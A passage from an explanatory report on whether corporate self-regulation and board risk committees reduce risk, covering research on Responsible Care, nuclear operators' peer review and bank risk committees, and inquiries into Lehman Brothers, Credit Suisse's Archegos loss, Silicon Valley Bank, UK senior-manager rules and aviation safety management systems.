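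The true effect of an inspection is probably somewhat larger than 3%, because inspectors never visited about a fifth of the workplaces selected by the lottery and later visited about a quarter of those not selected. Adjusting only for the missed visits raises the estimate to 4%, or 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection. An inspection cost the government about $3,400, so if the effect is real, the government spent roughly $4,250 for each serious injury it prevented, which seems like good value.

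The two studies measured injuries differently and covered different kinds of workplace, so the smaller effect in the later study doesn't directly contradict the earlier result. But the later study was much larger and had a better comparison group, so the effect of inspections in general is probably smaller than 9.5%. An occasional inspection appears to make a modest difference. The clothing buyers in Bangladesh put far more pressure on each factory, with six months of monitoring and the threat of losing most of its customers.

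### Responsible Care and the promise to self-police

Chemical companies tried to improve their shared reputation after the Bhopal disaster by setting rules for themselves. In 1988 the main US trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to join and promise to follow codes of practice on pollution, accident prevention and other matters. In its early years, the programme did not require outsiders to certify that members were following the codes, and it had no explicit penalties for those who weren't.

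*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of chemical firms that belonged to the industry's Responsible Care programme with those of non-members between 1987 and 1996. It found no evidence that the programme had made members improve faster. If anything, they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox argue that without penalties, a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without meeting its requirements.

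Members might have differed from other firms in ways that made their pollution harder to reduce. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this selection bias statistically and still found that plants owned by members polluted more than comparable plants owned by non-members.

*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), a companion study by the same two economists, was more favourable, finding that membership substantially reduced accidents. The results may differ because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while the costs of routine pollution fall mostly on the neighbours. That would fit Ayres and Braithwaite's prediction that companies often won't follow safety advice that costs them a lot. Neither study tested this explanation directly, however, and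 statistical corrections for selection bias are less reliable than random assignment.

In the mid-2000s the association began to require members to be certified by outside auditors. The data in these studies end before then, so they can't show whether certification helped. The experience in Gujarat suggests that whether it helps depends on who chooses and pays the auditors. In every market for outside audits that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited firm hired the auditor directly. Drug companies also have voluntary marketing codes, which the section on drug companies covers.

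Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their commitments to look for and report their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to do so, even though they most needed to improve.

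Facilities that had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment were also less likely to keep it. This is compatible with the finding about close surveillance, because a company that is already in trouble may promise whatever will satisfy the regulator and then do as little as possible once the pressure is off. Regular inspections give it a reason to keep going. Regulators also did not threaten firms at random, so they may have threatened the ones that were least likely to change.

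### The nuclear operators' institute

The case that scholars most often call a success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear companies founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how it works, and the title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Chemical companies had a similar worry, but there were far fewer nuclear operators, and each could see more easily which of the others was putting the industry at risk.

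The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other nuclear companies, who know what a well-run control room looks like and are harder to fool than outsiders. INPO then grades the plant. It keeps the grades from the public but has shared them with the chief executives of all its member companies at a private annual meeting, where an executive whose plant did badly had to sit among his peers while they learned about it. This put pressure on the person who could overrule everyone else at the company, and who might never have read a report from a safety committee several levels below.

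A poor grade from INPO could also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the nuclear companies' mutual insurer took INPO's assessments into account. Like a fine for taking a risk, a higher premium makes a company pay before any disaster happens, provided the insurer can tell which plants are dangerous.

INPO could not close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, could. Rees gives the example of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. For years INPO criticised how the plant was run, but the plant's managers did not fix the problems. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives soon left. INPO's warnings became much harder to ignore once the regulator had acted.

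US nuclear plants became safer and more reliable in the years after INPO's founding. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because every US nuclear operator belongs to it and there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators had a strong financial reason to avoid shutdowns. Peach Bottom suggests that peer pressure alone was not always enough, but one case can't show how often INPO persuaded a company to fix a problem before the regulator had to step in.

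## Statistical studies of bank risk committees

Banks are easier to compare than nuclear operators. The US has hundreds of listed banks, their share prices show daily how risky investors think they are, and some had risk committees years before others. In 2010 Congress required large banks to have one, so economists could also study what happened when banks that had chosen not to have a committee had to add one. Some studies find that banks with strong risk management fared better than others in the 2007–2008 financial crisis. But banks that added a committee because the law required it did not become measurably safer.

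### What the law requires

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was Congress's main response to the crisis. It required every listed bank holding company (a company that owns banks) with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*). The committee must be separate from the board's other committees, have an independent chair and meet at least once a quarter. All its members must understand risk management, and at least one must have experience in it. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion.

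The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY, which implemented this part of the Act in 2014, required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer. The officer must report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee, and so can warn directors even if the chief executive does not want to hear the warning.

These rules give the committee information and some independence, but no veto over particular loans or trades. They also place it under outside supervision. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that regulators read the committee's minutes, which makes it harder for a bank to have a committee that does nothing.

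The EU's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 requires a risk committee at banks that are significant because of their size, organisation or complexity, but sets no single size threshold. All the members must be non-executives, whereas the US rule requires only that the chair be independent. Under the directive, a bank can't remove its head of risk without the approval of the board in its supervisory role.

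Many large US banks had a risk committee before they were required to. Fifth Third Bancorp, for example, set up a compliance committee in 2002 and turned it into a risk and compliance committee a year later, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*. Stulz and colleagues found that 20% of large banks had a risk committee in 2003 and more than 45% had one from 2007 onwards. By 2018, 54% of listed banks with less than $10 billion in assets also had one, although they had never been required to.

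### An index of strong risk management

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large listed US banks, which together held 78% of the assets in the country's banking system. They read each bank's public filings from 1994 to 2009 and recorded six things:

1. whether the bank had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
2. whether that person was an executive officer
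3. whether they were among the bank's five highest-paid executives
4. how their pay compared with the chief executive's
5. whether at least one independent director on the board committee that oversaw risk had experience in banking or finance
6. whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks that year

They combined the six measures into a *risk management index*, using principal component analysis to avoid choosing the weights themselves. This method finds the weighted sum that best captures how the measures vary together. The index includes pay, which gives outsiders some idea of how much a bank values its risk officer's opinion. Most banks did not score well. The risk officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the yearly records, and in 69% of the records no independent director on the committee had worked in finance.

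The main outcome was *tail risk*, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had about 11% lower tail risk during the crisis. A bank that would otherwise have lost 10% of its value on a typical bad day lost about 9%. High-scoring banks also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the exact sizes of these effects, because the banks may have differed in other ways.

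It is less clear how the high-scoring banks avoided trouble. They seemed to have bought fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis, but the difference was not statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the biggest banks' very large holdings.

Selection bias could explain some of this, because cautious banks may also pay their risk officers well. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence of lasting differences in culture. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did.

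Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time to remove the effect of a permanent culture. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was about 13% lower. But a new chief executive who promoted the risk officer and sold risky assets at the same time could produce the same pattern. So they also predicted the strength of each bank's risk management from changes at other banks of a similar size after 1998, which the bank did not control. The result held. However, banks of similar size may have come under the same pressures, and Ellul and Yerramilli accept that it is very hard to separate the effect of risk management from a change in a bank's appetite for risk.

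*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined whom banks' chief risk officers reported to. According to a summary by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, banks' shares performed better in 2007 and 2008 if the chief risk officer reported to the board of directors, but having a risk committee made no difference.

### Banks that had to add a committee

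Dodd-Frank gave economists a better comparison, because some banks changed their organisation only to comply. Balasubramanyan and colleagues identified 52 banks above the $10 billion threshold both when the law passed and when regulators measured their assets in 2014. Of these, 38 already had a suitable committee and 14 had to create or change one. They compared how much risk changed in the two groups, a method called *difference-in-differences*. For example, if risk had fallen by 30% at the 38 banks as the crisis faded and by 40% at the other 14, the new or changed committees might explain the extra 10 percentage points.

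Risk fell slightly more at the banks that already had a committee, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price moved from day to day. The researchers also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, which should have been similar apart from the legal requirement, and again found no effect.

Only four banks had to add a chief risk officer. Their share prices became more volatile relative to those of the comparison banks, by 23% of the typical level. But four banks are weak evidence, and the effect disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009.

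The same economists later extended their data to 2018 and ran 120 tests using several measures of risk. They summarise the results in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). Risk was significantly lower in 3% of the tests, about what chance alone might produce, and significantly higher in 14%. The other 83% showed no clear effect.

This is good evidence against a large benefit, but a modest one could have gone unnoticed among 14 banks. Risk had also risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had committees, so it had further to fall afterwards, which could hide an improvement at the other banks. But leaving out the crisis years did not reveal an improvement in day-to-day volatility. Dodd-Frank also introduced other safeguards at the same time, such as stress tests, in which banks estimate their losses in a severe recession.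 These may have left less for a new committee to improve.

On average, the word "risk" appeared 170 times in a bank's filings for 2005 and 322 times in those for 2015. But Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no sign that its use grew more at banks that had to add a risk committee or a risk officer than at other banks.

### Does the risk officer's status matter more than having a committee?

The two main results so far do not directly contradict each other. Under Ellul and Yerramilli's broad definitions, every bank in their sample had a board committee responsible for risk throughout the study period and a chief risk officer by 2008, so their index distinguishes strong risk management from weak. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether having a committee or a risk officer helps at all. It is much easier to require a bank by law to appoint a risk officer than to make its other executives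 listen to that officer.

Other research also suggests that status matters. A 2009 study of mortgage lenders by Keys and colleagues, cited by Ellul and Yerramilli, found that borrowers defaulted less often on loans from lenders whose risk manager received a larger share of the top five executives' pay. The finding by Aebi and colleagues about reporting lines also supports this.

But when Ellul and Yerramilli split their index into two parts, the results did not clearly favour the risk officer. Banks whose board committees met often and included someone with financial experience had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk during the crisis. The risk officer's relative pay mainly predicted higher profits. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, banks with higher relative pay had lower tail risk than other banks, but banks with better committees did not. Neither measure predicted changes in tail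 risk within the same bank over time. An experienced committee may therefore matter as much as a powerful risk officer, and perhaps each needs the other, because even an officer with a good reporting line needs directors who understand the warning.

Risk officers may even encourage risk-taking. Balasubramanyan and colleagues describe research by the sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks took more risk with derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. The sociologists attribute this to *moral licensing*, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to be careless. A trader may worry less about a risky position if he thinks checking it is someone else's job.

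### Does it matter whether the bank chose to have a committee?

Stulz and colleagues argue that many banks without a risk committee had good reason not to have one. A bank that lends to local businesses can judge most of its risks from its accounts, which the audit committee already reviews. A bank that trades derivatives has to rely on estimates of what it might lose. These estimates have no standard rulebook, so a few expert directors who can question them are more useful there. In 2006 the banks with risk committees were indeed larger and more complex than the others, and had less capital to absorb losses.

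Stulz and colleagues tested whether requiring every large bank to have a risk committee achieves less than letting banks decide. They used data from 2003 to 2018, treating committees created before 2010 as voluntary and later ones as a response to the law requiring them. Risk did not fall at banks in the later group. Tail risk was lower at the earlier adopters after they set up a committee, but their share prices moved more from day to day.

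The clearest benefit came from expertise. Stulz and colleagues counted a committee member as an expert if they had an MBA, a master's degree in finance, or relevant experience, such as serving on another company's risk committee or as its chief financial officer. At banks that adopted a committee early, going from no experts to half the committee was associated with a fall in bad loans of 0.25% of assets, which is half the 0.5% average at banks with a committee. At banks that adopted one later, expertise was associated with more loan losses.

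Voluntary adoption did not always help. In 2006, before Dodd-Frank required them, 24 of the 61 large banks in the sample had risk committees. Stulz and colleagues found no evidence that these banks took less risk or performed better during the crisis, and the banks' return on assets was lower. In *Voluntary risk management committee formation*, Hines and Peters (2015) studied financial institutions that set up committees between 1994 and 2008. They found no consistent short-term improvement in risk or profits, and concluded that the committees mostly served to make the institutions look responsible. This is close to what Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling predicts.

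Even the better results for early adopters may reflect selection bias. Stulz and colleagues compare each bank with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between banks, but the banks still chose when to set up their committees.

### What the committees do with their time

Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of 19 risk committees in 2017, including 14 at banks, for more than two hours on average. The chairs described themselves as active. All 18 who answered a question about their main contact at the company named the chief risk officer, and the bank transcripts suggest that chairs and chief risk officers often spoke without the chief executive present. Some committees existed only because the law required them, but none of their chairs said they would return the work to the audit committee if the requirement ended.

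These are the chairs' own accounts, and people who agree to a long interview about their committee are probably proud of it. They also said they rarely disagreed with management about risk policy, with an average answer of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. As with the Israeli boards that rarely voted against the chief executive, this could mean that managers anticipate objections or that the committees raise few.

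On average, the committees spent 54% of their meeting time on regulatory matters. They often had to deal with the results of the last inspection or prepare for the next one. It is unclear how much this crowded out other work. Stulz and colleagues had two AI models read the bank transcripts and judge whether each committee had enough time for new or developing issues. Among the transcripts with a clear answer, 38% of committees did according to one model, and 75% according to the other.

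Outside supervision may strengthen a committee, but supervisors can also fill its agenda with questions that matter more to them than to the safety of the bank. The studies can't show which effect is larger, because regulators supervised every bank, whether or not it had a committee.

### Is lower risk the right measure?

A bank makes money by taking risks, so a good committee won't always reduce them. In an early version of their study, Stulz and colleagues (2021) argued that a committee can be valuable to shareholders even if it doesn't make the bank safer. Directors who trust the bank's estimates of its risks may reasonably let it take more risk.

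One alternative measure is the *Sharpe ratio*, which takes how much more a bank's shares return than a safe investment and divides it by the shares' volatility. Suppose a bank's shares earn 4 percentage points a year more than government bonds, with a volatility of 20%, giving a ratio of 0.2. The risk committee discovers that one trading desk takes large risks for very little profit. The bank closes the desk and expands its lending, and its shares now earn 6 points more than bonds, with a volatility of 24%. The bank has become riskier, but the ratio has risen to 0.25, so its owners earn more for each unit of risk. Stulz and colleagues found that the ratio rose at banks that had voluntarily set up committees with more expertise.

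But the Sharpe ratio measures only what shareholders gain. As in the release example, a risk worth taking for the owners can still be bad for everyone else, including deposit insurers and taxpayers. Congress wanted to prevent another financial crisis, and a higher Sharpe ratio doesn't show that one has become less likely.

Measures based on share prices have a similar weakness, because investors may worry less about a bank they expect the government to rescue. Bad loans and the estimated chance of default are closer to what the public cares about. Balasubramanyan and colleagues included the chance of default among their measures and found no consistent effect of having a committee. But they dropped banks that failed from their sample, so their study can't show whether committees prevent failure, the outcome that matters most to the public.

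## What inquiries into bank failures found

Inquiries into collapses and large losses cover the banks that the statistical studies leave out. Lehman Brothers, Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank all had risk committees before they lost billions of dollars. At each bank, internal figures showed the danger long before the loss. Each had also raised a risk limit that constrained it, or changed how it measured the risk to make it look smaller.

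### Lehman Brothers

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, after two years of increasingly risky investments in property and corporate loans. The court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) describes a risk department of about 450 people that the industry regarded as among the best. But the top job in market risk was vacant throughout 2007 and 2008, and the top job in credit risk from August 2006 to June 2007. Lehman's main limit was on its "risk appetite", the amount it was prepared to lose in a year. From 2006 to 2008, managers discussed the figures with the board's Finance and Risk Committee at every meeting.

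These discussions did little to restrain Lehman, because it kept raising the limit, first for 2007, then to make room for a huge purchase of apartment buildings, and again for 2008. Even so, Lehman "repeatedly exceeded its own internal risk limits and controls", according to the examiner's report (quoted in CNNMoney, 2010). The full board, chaired by Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, could overrule the committee. Executives also controlled what directors heard. At a finance committee meeting on 9 September 2008, they did not mention that Lehman had already pledged much of its emergency cash reserve to other banks. The directors found out on the evening of 14 September, hours before the bankruptcy.

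### How Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion on one client

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. When it collapsed in March 2021, the Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. A special committee of the bank's directors hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to find out why, and its team interviewed more than 80 people. The resulting *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) found no fraud or ill intent among the bank's staff, and no important gap in the design of its risk controls.

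Archegos bet on share prices mostly through *swaps* with banks. If a share rose, the bank paid Archegos the gain, and if it fell, Archegos paid the bank the loss. The bank could offset the bet by holding the shares itself, so its main risk was that the shares would fall and Archegos would be unable to pay. To cover this risk, Archegos put down a deposit, called *margin*. In 2019 Credit Suisse cut the standard deposit from an average of 20% of a position's value to 7.5%, after Archegos told it that a competitor required less.

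The deposit on each swap also stayed the same in dollars, usually for two years. Suppose a client puts down $7.5 million on $100 million of shares, and the shares double in value. The deposit is now less than 4% of the position. If the client withdraws its gains and the shares then fall by 20%, the client owes the bank $40 million. If it can't pay, the bank keeps the deposit and loses $32.5 million. Credit Suisse could have avoided much of this risk by using *dynamic margining*, which raises the deposit as a position becomes larger or riskier.

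Credit Suisse had two main limits on what it could lose if Archegos defaulted. *Potential exposure*, an estimate of the maximum loss that ignores the most unlikely 5% of outcomes, was supposed to stay below $20 million. *Scenario exposure*, the loss in a simulated market crash, was supposed to stay below $250 million. The UK companies in which the bank recorded the swaps had their own scenario limits. Archegos broke all these limits, and the bank repeatedly found a way to let it continue.

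| Date | Exposure to Archegos | Limit at the time | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure above $200 million | $20 million | Asked the trading side if it was comfortable with the deposits, and it said yes |
| July 2020 | Scenario exposure of $828 million | $250 million | Discussed a new margin system but never introduced it |
| September 2020 | Scenario exposure of nearly $500 million | $250 million | Had just switched to a milder scenario, called "Bad Week" |
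| October 2020 | Scenario exposure of about $800 million at the first UK company | $400 million | Raised that company's limit to $900 million temporarily |
| December 2020 | Scenario exposure above $800 million at a second UK company | $800 million | Had moved the swaps there because its limit was higher |
| February 2021 | Potential exposure of $550 million | $50 million | Had just raised this limit from $20 million, and the main scenario limit to $500 million |

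The increases in February came soon after the bank downgraded Archegos's credit rating. Staff had some excuse for ignoring the potential exposure figures, because a new method of calculating them gave erratic results, but the crash scenarios showed the same danger.

Around September 2020, the junior credit risk analyst who covered Archegos complained to his supervisor that everyone he trusted to "have a backbone" had left the trading side's own risk unit, and that a former salesman who had handled the bank's relationship with Archegos now ran it. His supervisor agreed. When they raised the matter with the unit, it told them it was making progress.

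In March 2020, Credit Suisse lost $214 million on a fund called Malachite, which had brought the bank $6.9 million in revenue in total. In response, the bank set up the Counterparty Oversight Committee, a management committee that reviewed clients, such as Archegos, that posed a large risk compared with the revenue they generated. The investment bank's chief risk officer and chief operating officer chaired the committee. Its members included the head of equities, whose division earned the revenue from Archegos.

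The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, on 29 September 2020. Its papers showed potential exposure of $395 million and scenario exposure of $921 million. Staff told members that Archegos borrowed about twice as heavily as similar funds, and that it was not unusual for its portfolio to gain or lose 25% in a month. The head of the trading side's risk unit said that his unit and the credit risk department had already agreed on what to do. The committee asked the credit risk department to report any changes, and requested two pieces of analysis, which nobody produced. It decided to return to Archegos at "a future meeting" but set no deadline for getting Archegos back under its limits.

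A few days later, the credit risk department asked for the temporary increase to $900 million. It gave several reasons not to worry, one of which was that the committee had just discussed Archegos. One of the committee's two chairs, who was also the chief risk officer of the UK companies, approved the increase.

By February 2021, Credit Suisse's credit risk department wanted Archegos to post another $1 billion as collateral. The trading side said this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and requested $750 million instead. On 18 February, Archegos agreed to $500 million, most of which was spare money it already held at the bank. Eight days earlier, software engineers had told the head of the risk unit that the fund would owe a further $3 billion if the bank applied the rules it used for Archegos's ordinary share portfolio. He asked for less strict rules. The bank then proposed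 terms that would have required about $1.3 billion, and Archegos ignored the proposal.

The committee discussed Archegos again on 8 March 2021. Archegos's positions at the bank had grown to $21 billion, while the next-largest client in the same business had $5 billion. The committee decided to move Archegos to dynamic margining "within the next couple of weeks". If there was no progress by the middle of the following week, the bank would ask for an extra $250 million. Nobody present could later recall how they arrived at this figure, which was less than a fifth of what the bank had already proposed. Nobody seems to have told the committee the larger figure, and members don't seem to have asked for it. The deadline passed without progress, and the bank never collected the $250 million.

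Between 11 and 19 March, Archegos withdrew $2.4 billion of its gains from Credit Suisse. The bank had no legal right to refuse, but it could have demanded a larger deposit at three days' notice. Staff regarded this as a "nuclear" option because Archegos might leave. The shares Archegos had bet on most heavily started to plunge on 22 March. Two days later, Archegos told Credit Suisse it couldn't pay the $2.7 billion it would owe the next morning. The investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer said they first heard about Archegos that evening.

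In 2020 and 2021, Archegos appeared 45 times in papers for meetings of four other risk committees, usually on crowded slides with figures four to six weeks old. Minutes record a discussion of it at only eight of those meetings. Material sent to the board mentioned Archegos once, on page 47 of an appendix in December 2020.

Nobody overruled the Counterparty Oversight Committee. Its rules provided for taking a case to more senior executives only if members disagreed, and they did not. Members mostly stayed quiet about clients outside their own part of the bank, so the people who earned money from a client faced little challenge. One member said the committee had no "teeth", but it could order the bank to reduce a risk, and it never fully used that power on Archegos.

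Credit Suisse had a great deal of information about Archegos and bore the $5.5 billion loss itself, yet it failed to act. The release example suggested that good information should be most useful in such a case, when the danger threatens the company itself. The trading side expected about $40 million in revenue from Archegos in 2021, so covering the loss would have taken more than 130 years at that rate. But managers could easily imagine losing an important client, and Archegos had always paid on time. The bank later removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos*.

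Credit Suisse's directors commissioned the Paul, Weiss inquiry, which gave them some influence over what it examined. US rules require the board or chief executive of a company that deals in swaps to review risk reports every quarter. The inquiry's report does not discuss whether anyone at Credit Suisse did so, according to *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess*, a commentary on the trade news site Risk.net.

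### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which had grown to more than $200 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. The Federal Reserve (2023), which supervised SVB, blamed senior managers for failing to manage basic risks and the board for failing to hold them accountable. SVB had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, it changed its assumption about how long customers would keep their money in the bank, which made the risk look smaller but didn't reduce it. Its chief risk officer left around the same time, and SVB had no replacement for most of the year before it failed. Managers also gave the board too little information about the risks. Executives' pay was linked to short-term profits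 and the share price but not to managing risk, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Fed faults itself, Silicon Valley Bank executives for collapse* (2023).

Supervisors could overrule anyone at Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve concluded that its staff had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming and had not done enough about the problems they found. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners had acted more like management consultants and should have concentrated on the basic financial risks that destroyed the bank. Since bank risk committees spend about half their time on regulatory matters, a committee that works hard to satisfy such examiners may also miss the main danger. The failure cost the US deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's inspector general, as quoted by the blog beSpacific.

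### Making one manager responsible for each risk

Two executives jointly ran the part of Credit Suisse that dealt with Archegos, and neither believed he was in charge of the bank's US swaps business. A UK parliamentary commission had complained about a similar problem after the 2008 crisis, when senior bankers escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. In 2016 the UK introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which is meant to make a particular person answerable for each important part of a bank.

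A bank must get regulators' approval before it appoints a senior manager, such as a chief risk officer. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The bank must also certify every year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. A committee can still discuss a risky client, but a senior manager can't rely on that discussion and may have to show what they did afterwards.

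The regime did not prevent the Archegos loss. According to a notice from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, Credit Suisse staff in the US negotiated and oversaw the swaps, but the bank recorded them in UK companies. The regime had applied to those companies for five years. Their chief risk officer knew that Archegos was breaking its limits and approved higher ones.

It is hard to say whether the regime has made other banks safer. In a 2020 evaluation, the PRA reported that most firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. But firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and reports of better behaviour don't show that banks have taken fewer dangerous risks.

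In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed simplifying the regime, aiming to halve its burden on firms. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 responses to the government's proposals. A large majority supported removing the annual certification of less senior staff from the law. Some firms said they had to carry out thousands of assessments a year, and several called the certificate a formality, which makes it sound like the decoupled programmes that Meyer and Rowan describe. A small minority thought certification helped people below the top level take responsibility. Many of the responses came from firms that pay for the system, so they are better evidence of its costs than of its benefits.

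The first changes, mostly in effect since 24 April 2026, were modest, such as those to criminal record checks and temporary cover for absent senior managers (FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) lists them all). The larger changes need a new law, which the government included in its programme for Parliament in May 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026). Regulators could then write their own, lighter rules on certification, and let banks fill some senior roles by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. People in those roles would still be personally accountable, which seems the most important part to keep because the other requirements exist mainly to support it.

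### Banks that avoided the losses

Inquiries start with a disaster and look backwards, so they can make ordinary weaknesses look like causes. The Counterparty Oversight Committee met about once a month and usually discussed four or five clients, which comes to around 50 reviews a year. If it set no firm deadline in any of them and one client defaulted, investigators would reasonably criticise the missing deadline, but the other 49 reviews would have lacked one too. To know how much deadlines matter, investigators would also need to study clients that did not default and committees that did set deadlines.

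Inquiries also miss committees that succeed. If the committee had forced Archegos to put down another $3 billion in 2020, Archegos might have taken its business elsewhere. Credit Suisse would then have lost a profitable client but avoided the $5.5 billion loss, and nobody would have held an inquiry.

Credit Suisse can be only partly compared with the other banks that dealt with Archegos. Nomura lost about $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley about $1 billion and UBS $774 million, while Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo reported immaterial losses. Paul, Weiss thought that other banks had probably demanded larger deposits as Archegos's positions grew, which may have led Archegos to move some positions to Credit Suisse. But some banks may also have lost less because they sold their Archegos-related shares quickly, and Paul, Weiss did not investigate what the other banks' risk committees had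 done.

In 2008, supervisors from five countries compared large financial firms that had suffered badly in the previous year's mortgage crisis with firms that had done better. The more successful firms shared information across departments more effectively. Some had spotted the danger as early as mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to reduce their exposure while it was still fairly cheap to do so.

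Goldman Sachs is the best-known example of a bank that acted on an early warning. In December 2006, its mortgage traders lost small amounts of money for several days in a row. The chief financial officer, David Viniar, called a meeting of traders and risk managers, and the bank started to cut its exposure to mortgages. The journalist Joe Nocera described the meeting in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2009. It was not a meeting of a formal risk committee, but the warning, which came from daily profit figures, reached an executive who could make the traders change course.

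Goldman Sachs's response protected the bank more than it protected other people. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that the bank had gone on to sell mortgage securities to clients while betting that similar securities would fall in value.

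## Safety boards in aviation: accident inquiries and audits

Goldman Sachs limited its mortgage losses because an executive who could act on them learned of several bad days in a row. US airlines must routinely look for early signs of danger, and their fatal crashes have become very rare. Boeing, which builds many of their aircraft, adopted a similar routine and gave its board a permanent safety committee after two of its 737 MAX jets crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of a new 737 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had left out four bolts.

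### How a hazard report moves through an airline

A *safety management system* is a routine for finding hazards, rating them, acting on them and checking the results. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has required airlines to have one since 2018, according to the news site DT Next.

In an invented example, a co-pilot notices just before take-off that the wing flaps are in the wrong position. She corrects them and the flight leaves normally. No passenger or inspector will know, so the airline may learn about the mistake only if she reports it, and she may keep quiet if she expects to be punished.

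Many US airlines have an Aviation Safety Action Program, through which pilots can report their own mistakes. Representatives of the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA read each report together. If they accept it, the FAA does not fine the pilot or suspend her licence for an honest mistake, and the airline normally agrees not to discipline her. They reject reports that involve crimes, alcohol, drugs or deliberate disregard for safety. Under this system of *non-punitive reporting*, the FAA gives up the chance to punish some violations, but it would never have heard of many of them otherwise.

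The airline's safety staff compare the co-pilot's report with others and with data from the aircraft's recorders. They find nine similar cases since the airline shortened a checklist in the spring. They rate the hazard by how likely an accident is and how bad it could be. Taking off without flaps can kill everyone on board, so they treat even a small chance as serious. A manager puts the missing line back in the checklist, and three months later the staff check the flight data again to see whether the mistake has stopped. They also tell pilots why the checklist changed, which gives other pilots a reason to report problems.

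One person, the *accountable executive*, answers for an airline's whole safety system. This is usually the chief executive, because the FAA's rules require someone who controls the company's money and staff. That executive is therefore responsible if the safety department has too few people to read the reports. But the airline decides how much risk is acceptable, so this is still a form of self-regulation.

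The requirement reached aircraft makers later. When the FAA asked for their views in 2009, Boeing replied that it expected the benefits for its own safety to be "small" and would prefer companies to adopt the system voluntarily. The exchange appears in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the February 2024 report of an expert panel that Congress ordered after the 737 MAX crashes. In 2015 Boeing promised to introduce a safety management system as part of a settlement over alleged quality and certification lapses. Congress told the FAA in 2020 to make the system compulsory for manufacturers, and the agency did so in April 2024 with the rule *Safety Management Systems*. The rule also covers charter airlines and air tours, and gives companies one to three years to comply (FAA, 2024); Boeing has until 2027.

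### Boeing employees who sign for the FAA

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets some companies' employees approve designs on its behalf. This is called *delegated certification*, and Boeing's current arrangement dates from 2009.

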